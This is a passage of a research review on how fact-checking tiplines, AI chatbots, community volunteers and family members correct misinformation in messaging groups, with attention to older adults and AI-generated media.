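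New claims are a harder test. Since February 2026, Full Fact has routinely asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about the claims it is checking just before it publishes, when the models can't yet copy its answer. Some models identified political banners made with AI as genuine and attributed a hoax council poster to the council. Others misidentified pictures and footage from elsewhere as coming from Iran or Israel. A tipline would receive similar new visual claims during a war or an election.

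Other tests from 2026 had mixed results, partly because their questions differed. In February, Stanford HAI gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's news, across six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots got more than 90% right. They did worse in Hindi, and their accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. Forwarded rumours often contain one, such as a real hospital offering an invented cure, so the 90% figure probably overstates how well chatbots would check them.

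Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. That figure includes long answers with a single small error, which a multiple-choice test would miss because it records only whether the model chose the right option. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) has a more favourable headline, which says that chatbots did "surprisingly well". NPR and the company NewsGuard based their 30 questions on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025.

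None of these studies tested what happens when a 75-year-old forwards a compressed video without a caption. A chatbot that handles a clearly worded question well may do much worse if it first has to identify the claim in the video.

#### An agent that works overnight

The case for AI checking has become stronger in the past few months. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, media-literacy researcher Caulfield (2026) describes an AI agent that he tuned on a couple of hundred examples and then ran on another 82 photographs from X. These included real and fake pictures, old and new, some with false captions. The agent had nearly finished by the time he had made his morning coffee, and he judged its checks far better than almost any person could have produced.

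At that rate, one agent would check 574 photographs a week, more than the doubled load in the Cofacts example. It also doesn't always need a match. Many of its checks drew on older ones, which Caulfield considers normal because most fact-checking reuses earlier work. Others were original. His software couldn't read Google's SynthID watermark, so it had to find other evidence that one picture was AI-generated.

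Caulfield built the agent, judged its results himself and published no score, so his enthusiasm doesn't show how accurate it is. The photographs also came from public posts, where an agent can check the account, the date and the replies, while a clip forwarded on LINE may have none of these.

Even so, such agents could shift most of the volunteers' effort from writing to reviewing. If an agent drafted answers to all 500 messages and a volunteer needed five minutes to check each draft, reviewing would take about 42 hours a week. That is half of the 83 hours that Cofacts' current load might take at 20 minutes per reply. Volunteers would save no time if they had to repeat the research to catch errors, and the time saved would be worthless if they approved drafts without reading the sources.

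#### Which bots the apps allow

A service also needs the app's permission to run such a bot. Since January 2026, WhatsApp's business terms have barred companies from using its business platform mainly to offer a general AI assistant, but businesses can still use AI as part of another service. European regulators challenged this restriction in June. A fact-checker's bot that uses AI to explain published checks seems to fit the terms, while one that answers any question from a model's general knowledge comes closer to what they prohibit.

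Meta has put its own assistant in WhatsApp, so many people can ask it about a rumour without finding a fact-checker's number. This would reduce the workload of tiplines, but their staff would no longer see those questions, and a hundred people asking about the same video would have been a sign that it needed checking. LINE allows only one bot per group, so a family with Auntie Meiyu would have to remove it before adding an AI assistant.

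### Does community checking scale better?

A July 2026 review supports the idea that volunteers can handle more content than professionals, though mainly for public social media. In *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) examined 21 peer-reviewed studies published between 2022 and 2025 and rated each approach on trust, scalability and impact (its effect on what people believe and share).

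They concluded that community checking is faster and scales better, while professionals tend to earn more trust but respond slowly. Neither did well on all three measures. Thirteen of the studies were about Community Notes on X or its predecessor, Birdwatch, and 11 were North American. Only two were about anything close to the services for private chats: Zhao and Naaman's comparison of Cofacts with professionals, and the interviews with organisations trying to reach villages in India.

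Some of the ratings are weakly supported. In the findings appendix, Brandtzaeg and colleagues rate trust in professionals as high in the Cofacts study because volunteers cited them in 454 of 897 cases. That shows volunteers found professional articles useful, but it doesn't show that the people who asked trusted them more. In another of the studies, an experiment with 859 Americans, participants found professional fact-checkers and community notes equally credible.

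The obstacle to scaling also differs between services. One study in the review covers more than 64,000 people who had signed up for X's Community Notes, while Cofacts has a dozen active volunteers in a typical week. On X, the bottleneck is getting support for a note from people who usually disagree. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 15.5 hours and a study in which the crowd beat experts in fewer than 6% of cases. Cofacts volunteers came first in 86% of new cases, largely because nobody has to approve their replies. But a sudden rise in submissions would hurt Cofacts because so few people write replies.

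Large platforms don't necessarily cover more of what matters, either. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that Instagram's crowd-written notes covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. That comparison includes only posts the professionals had debunked, so it leaves out those that only the crowd caught. In the Cofacts study, 97.6% of the volunteers' fact-checks had no matching professional fact-check.

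Augenstein and colleagues, several of whom work for fact-checking organisations, add that checking some claims requires gathering new information, for example by calling a witness or a hospital. Extra volunteers would provide this only if they were willing to make the calls.

Brandtzaeg and colleagues recommend a hybrid system in which the community finds and annotates content and professionals review claims that are widespread or could do serious harm. They grouped the studies as professional, community or comparative, with no category for working hybrids, so this is more a reasonable proposal than a tested result. Its success would depend on how much the volunteers pass on. If Cofacts received 500 new messages a week and sent only 5% of them to Taiwan FactCheck Center, that would be 25 cases, about two and a half times as many fact-checks as the Center published in an average week in 2025.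 Even if the Center dropped all its other work, volunteers could refer only about one message in 50 without exceeding that output.

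## Do corrections change what older group members believe and share?

Researchers have studied whether corrections persuade people by showing them corrections in experiments and by examining real corrections in Indian WhatsApp groups. The experiments produced more encouraging results. Nearly all of this work concerns text rumours and ordinary pictures from before AI video became cheap, and most participants were well under 60.

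### What happens when people see a correction

The most encouraging result comes from Badrinathan and Chauchard (2024), in *“I Don’t Think That’s True, Bro!” Social Corrections of Misinformation in India*. In June 2019 they showed about 5,100 people screenshots of invented WhatsApp group chats. The participants were Hindi speakers recruited through Facebook, according to Chowdhury (2020), in *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?*. The nine chats covered politics, health and sport. In each chat, one user posted a rumour and another replied. In the comparison group's version, the reply was "thank you". Everyone else saw a correction, which ranged from a simple expression of doubt to a rebuttal citing a newspaper or a fact-checking site.

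People who saw a correction believed the rumours substantially less, even when a rumour was tied to their group identity. Political loyalty did not consistently weaken the effect. Citing a source made corrections slightly more effective for only a minority of the rumours, so an unsourced reply such as "I don't think that's true, bro" worked about as well as one that referred to a fact-check.

That is good news for a relative who has no time to look anything up, but it also means readers responded more to the objection than to the evidence. In ThePrint's *Fake news is here to stay. But it can be countered easily*, the two researchers suggest that WhatsApp add a simple way to express doubt. They also warn that doubt might discredit a true story just as easily, and that political actors have reasons to use it that way.

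*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment, on which Badrinathan also worked, that found only small effects. In March 2021, 1,000 people in each of three countries saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw the posts alone. A second saw four of the false posts with a short comment debunking them, and a third saw the same kind of comment with a link to a fact-check. Participants rated how accurate each claim was and how likely they were to share the post, both from 0 to 3. The table shows how much the corrections changed the average rating.

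| | Belief, comment only | Belief, comment and link | Sharing, comment only | Sharing, comment and link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brazil** | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| **India** | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| **United Kingdom** | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

Only the two Indian figures for comments with links were statistically significant. In that group, average belief fell from about 1.5 to 1.3, where 1 means "not very accurate" and 2 means "somewhat accurate". British participants averaged below 1 without any correction, so there was little belief to reduce. The median age was between 25 and 34 in India, between 35 and 44 in Brazil and around 50 in Britain.

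The experiment may understate the effect of a good fact-check, since the comments were short and nobody could click the links. But most people would also write a short comment in a family chat.

#### Who sends it, and in what form

In *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp*, Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues tested whether a correction's sender and format matter. The project's first report, *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), describes the design. Participants in India, Nigeria and Pakistan each named someone close to them or a casual acquaintance, who either shared their politics or didn't. They read a false story that suited their political views, then received a correction and imagined that this person had sent it. The correction was a text, an image or a voice message, which made 12 combinations of sender and format.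 Participants rated their belief in the story before and after the correction.

Corrections sent as voice messages held people's interest better and reduced belief in misinformation more than text or images, though the researchers could compare formats only in India and Pakistan. Participants were more willing to pass on a correction from a close contact or from someone who shared their politics, and most willing when the sender was both. Closeness made no difference if participants didn't believe the correction.

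This suggests that a voice note from a grandchild might correct an older relative more effectively than a forwarded link. Interviewees said they could listen to voice messages with the phone in a pocket, which would also help someone who finds small text tiring. But only 11% of the Indian participants and 9% of the Pakistani ones were over 40, and the experiment predates cheap voice cloning. A family that comes to trust voice notes is also easier to deceive with a cloned voice.

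#### When the bot is wrong

Checking services make mistakes, particularly about synthetic media, and one experiment shows how readily people accept these mistakes. Lim and Perrault (2024), in *Fact Checking Chatbot*, showed 527 Singapore residents 16 headlines, each in a mock WhatsApp chat where a bot labelled it true or false. Half of the labels were deliberately wrong. Participants judged each headline, and the researchers scored their accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4, where random answers would average 2.5.

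Participants averaged 2.92 when the label was right and 2.44 when it was wrong. They agreed with 71% of the correct labels and 53% of the incorrect ones. Because every headline had a label, the study can't show whether people do better with a bot than without one.

Some labels identified the checker as the government, the newspaper *The Straits Times* or an AI system. Participants said they trusted the government most (5.45 out of 7) and AI least (4.51), yet they followed 68% of the AI system's labels and 58% of the government's. Many of the headlines concerned government policy, so some people may have doubted the government's judgment of its own policies. Naming AI as the checker also widened the gap in accuracy between correct labels (3.02) and incorrect ones (2.33). If a group bot wrongly labels a real video as AI-generated, the family may well believe it. Only 48 of the participants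 were 65 or older, and the results aren't split by age.

### What happened in real groups

*Community‐Driven Fact‐Checking on WhatsApp* is based on two sets of messages from Indian political groups. Garimella collected the first during the 2019 election from public groups, where most members were strangers. The second, from late 2019 and early 2020, came from 417 private groups in Uttar Pradesh made up mainly of party workers who knew one another.

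Garimella looked for corrections by searching for the word "fake", misspellings such as "fack" and "feke", and translations into Indian languages. The search returned 1,986 messages from the public groups and 123 from the private ones. Annotators read each message in context, found the post it referred to and checked whether that post was false. They kept 1,250 corrections from the public groups and 84 from the private ones. Many of the discarded messages came from people who called a post fake because they disagreed with it.

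People can correct a rumour without using the search term. Garimella chose the term after reading the replies to hundreds of images already identified as false. It or one of its variants appeared in almost 99% of the corrections, and most of the others were sarcastic emojis or memes. This method probably suits political groups better than family chats. If a daughter writes "please ask your doctor before you stop the tablets", she is correcting her mother, but the search would miss it. It would also miss corrections made in a private message or over dinner.

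Garimella estimates that members corrected about 11% of the misinformation in the private groups. Much of the rest agreed with the group's politics or disappeared under later posts, and only three corrections addressed a false post that favoured the group's own side. Nearly half of the corrections in private groups were polite, such as "this is fake brother", and hardly any gave evidence. Across both sets, fewer than six linked to a fact-checking website, although India had more than 25 fact-checking organisations.

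Garimella examined whether people who received corrections changed their behaviour. He compared their activity in the week before and the week after a correction with that of randomly chosen users over similar periods, and found no significant change in how much they posted or how quickly they replied. In the private groups, he also found no fall in the misinformation they posted. After being corrected, 62% posted at least one more false item.

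Some members took offence. When one member said that a post looked fake, the person who had shared it demanded to know what he hoped to achieve by saying so and insisted it had been on television. In another group, one member left over a false report that a former finance minister had died, complaining about all the fake news. The person who had corrected the report then announced they were leaving too.

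How often people post is weak evidence of what they believe, and with only 84 corrections in the private groups, the test could have missed a modest fall in misinformation. The groups were also 97% male, and although they included members of all ages, the results don't separate older members from younger ones.

#### Why both results can be true

In an experiment, researchers put a correction directly under the rumour, show it to everyone in the treatment group and ask about the rumour immediately. In a real chat, usually nobody objects to a rumour. When somebody does, other members may have posted half a dozen pictures between the rumour and the correction.

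The largest fall in belief that Altay and colleagues found was 10.8%, in India. If members correct 11% of false posts and everyone reads the corrections, a rough estimate of the average fall across all false posts is 0.11 × 10.8%, or about 1.2%. In the more varied groups that Garimella and colleagues studied, members corrected only two of 275 false messages. At that rate, the average fall would be less than 0.1%.

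The studies also measured different people. The mock-chat participants were onlookers who hadn't posted the rumour and had no pride at stake, while Garimella followed people who had posted rumours. A correction might have no effect on someone who forwards videos every day but still stop a relative in the group from believing one of them. The group data can't show whether this happens, because onlookers who change their minds rarely say so.

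### Correcting an older relative

Corrections are rare partly because people are reluctant to challenge their elders. Shahid and colleagues review studies of WhatsApp users in India, Singapore and the United States, which found that younger members usually ignore misinformation from elderly relatives to avoid conflict. In the interviews for *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries*, some Nigerians said it was against their culture to correct seniors or people of higher status. Of the 60 people interviewed in Nigeria and India, the researchers identified only four who routinely corrected others: two journalists, a librarian and a retired professor.

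Researchers disagree about whether closeness makes correction easier. For *Reconsidering Misinformation in WhatsApp Groups* (2023), Kuru, Campbell and colleagues surveyed 3,664 WhatsApp users in Singapore, Turkey and the United States. Members of smaller, closer groups trusted one another more, and higher trust was associated with more corrections. However, Shahid and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to correct misinformation in groups with weak ties.

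Part of the disagreement may come from how "close" is defined. The survey put family groups and groups of close friends in one category, but someone may happily tell an old schoolfriend that a story is nonsense and never say it to a grandmother. Kuru and colleagues also found that trust made people less likely to suspect misinformation in the group, so members who would be comfortable correcting one another may see less need to.

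Older people sometimes avoid conflict by not correcting younger relatives, so deference to age isn't the only reason for staying silent. For *What Explains the Spread of Misinformation in Online Personal Messaging Networks?* (2024), researchers at Loughborough University interviewed 102 people in the UK. One interviewee, whom Nieman Lab calls Jenny, was a retired woman in north London whose nieces and nephews posted conspiracy theories about 5G and COVID-19 in the family group. She knew the posts were wrong, but she had stopped reading many of them and didn't reply.

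When members don't challenge a message, others can take their silence for agreement. Some interviewees discussed their doubts in a smaller chat rather than in the group. A mother who doubted a vaccine message in a school group of about 30 parents asked a friend privately whether it was right, but felt too cowardly to challenge it in front of everyone.

A private correction spares the sender embarrassment and might work better than a public one. Garimella acknowledges this possibility, but his data couldn't show it. If a son privately persuades his mother that a diabetes video is false, though, the other eight people in a group of ten still have the video and haven't seen a correction. She could post the correction herself, so that she is protecting the family rather than being corrected. It is not known whether many people would do this.

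It may also help if the messenger belongs to the recipient's community. *Social proximity and misinformation* (Armand, 2022) reports a field experiment with slum residents in two Indian cities that have Hindu-Muslim tensions. Messages about health reduced misinformation tied to religious identity when the sender and receiver shared a religion. An older person might accept a correction from a fellow worshipper at their temple or mosque that they would dismiss from a stranger or a grandchild.

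#### Agreeing on rules in advance

About a third of the Loughborough interviewees (33 of 102) talked about group rules. Chadwick explains in *New Study* that some people used them to keep misinformation out without confronting someone each time. In a close family, questioning a message can feel like questioning the person who sent it. If the family has already agreed to give a source for any medical advice they post, a niece can ask her aunt for one without accusing her.

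Rules work less well in larger groups of neighbours or colleagues, where people may assume that enforcing them is somebody else's job and pay less attention. The study relied on interviews and didn't measure how much misinformation the rules prevented. A rule that members must give a source would also need some care with synthetic media, since a member could cite "a doctor on YouTube" who may be AI-generated.

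WhatsApp groups of strangers may be riskier than family groups. *Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation* (Kalogeropoulos and Rossini, 2025) used two national surveys in Brazil and found that people in groups with no personal ties reported more exposure to misinformation and more belief in it. This is a correlation, and people inclined to believe misinformation may seek out such groups. But an older relative could forward a rumour from a group of strangers to the family chat, where it would gain credibility because the family trusts the sender.

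### What older adults want from a chatbot

Relatives who added Auntie Meiyu to their groups found that a bot can take over the awkward task of correcting people. Peng and colleagues asked older people what such a bot should do, in five online workshops in December 2021. The 17 participants were Americans aged about 50 to 76, averaging 63.5. They invented characters who ran into health misinformation, then designed a chatbot to help those characters.

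The participants' stories were more about falling out over a false claim than failing to recognise one. In one scenario, Dick and Jane lived in different states and argued about COVID-19. The participants wanted a bot that both could consult during the argument. It would stay calm, point out factual errors and acknowledge that their experiences might have differed because of where they lived.

They wanted this to happen in a private channel with only the two people and the bot. That would be easier on someone's pride than a group bot's public verdict, but it would exclude the onlookers, who benefited most clearly in the experiments.

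Participants in all five workshops also wanted the bot to check facts. They asked for background on where a claim came from, and one suggested that the bot tell users later if the evidence on something they had asked about changed. That would suit health advice, which can go out of date. In three workshops, people wanted the bot to teach them how to judge a claim because, as one participant argued, making the research too easy would take away a citizen's responsibility to be informed. They didn't want it to dismiss an article for something as superficial as an emotional tone.

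These participants may be unusual, because Peng and colleagues chose most of them for doing well in an earlier test of telling true health articles from false ones, and all could use Zoom. Several worried about other older people who were less willing to change their minds. An 80-year-old who believes the AI-generated doctor may have no interest in a lesson on critical thinking. The workshops also produced only ideas for a bot, so nobody has tested whether such a mediator changes what either side believes.

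### Better judgement or more doubt?

Training could reach people before a rumour does, and it doesn't require anyone to correct a parent in public. *Countering Misinformation* reports that a classroom programme in India had effects on students that were still measurable four months later, much longer than most correction experiments run. The effects also extended to political misinformation. The students' parents became better at judging information too, apparently because their children passed on what they had learned.

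This is a promising way to reach a household, since a teenager can explain a lesson at dinner without telling anyone they were wrong. But most parents of school pupils are well under 60, and the programme wasn't designed around synthetic media. Published trials that train people over 60 to recognise AI-generated video or voices, or that correct them after they have believed one, are hard to find even for 2025 and 2026. Li and colleagues found that participants improved after a few practice examples, but didn't report results for older people.

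It is therefore unclear whether such training would improve older people's judgement or only make them more suspicious, and a badly designed trial could miss the difference. Suppose participants label 60% of AI clips and 20% of real clips as AI before a course, and 80% and 40% afterwards. A test containing only AI clips would show a large improvement, but on an equal mix of AI and real clips, participants would score 70% both times. In a family chat where 20 of 1,000 clips are AI-generated, they would catch four more AI clips after the course but wrongly doubt 196 more real ones.

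The evidence on ordinary misinformation is mixed. Altay and colleagues found that correcting false posts did not reduce trust in true posts. Average belief in the true posts rose by 0.001 after comments without links and by 0.04 after comments with links, and neither change was statistically significant. They note that in earlier research, fact-checking warnings also affected posts without a warning, including by lowering belief in true ones.

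In Singapore, participants judged false headlines more accurately (2.79) than true ones (2.57), although the bot had mislabelled equal numbers of each. The gap was widest when the bot didn't name a checker (2.88 against 2.46). Participants may have tended to disbelieve headlines in general, and naming a checker may have partly offset this. The choice of headlines may also explain the gap, because several of the true ones were favourable to the government.

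A correction about one file seems less likely to spread doubt than general advice to distrust videos. If a grandmother learns that a hospital doesn't offer the cure described in a video, she has no new reason to doubt a flood warning an hour later.
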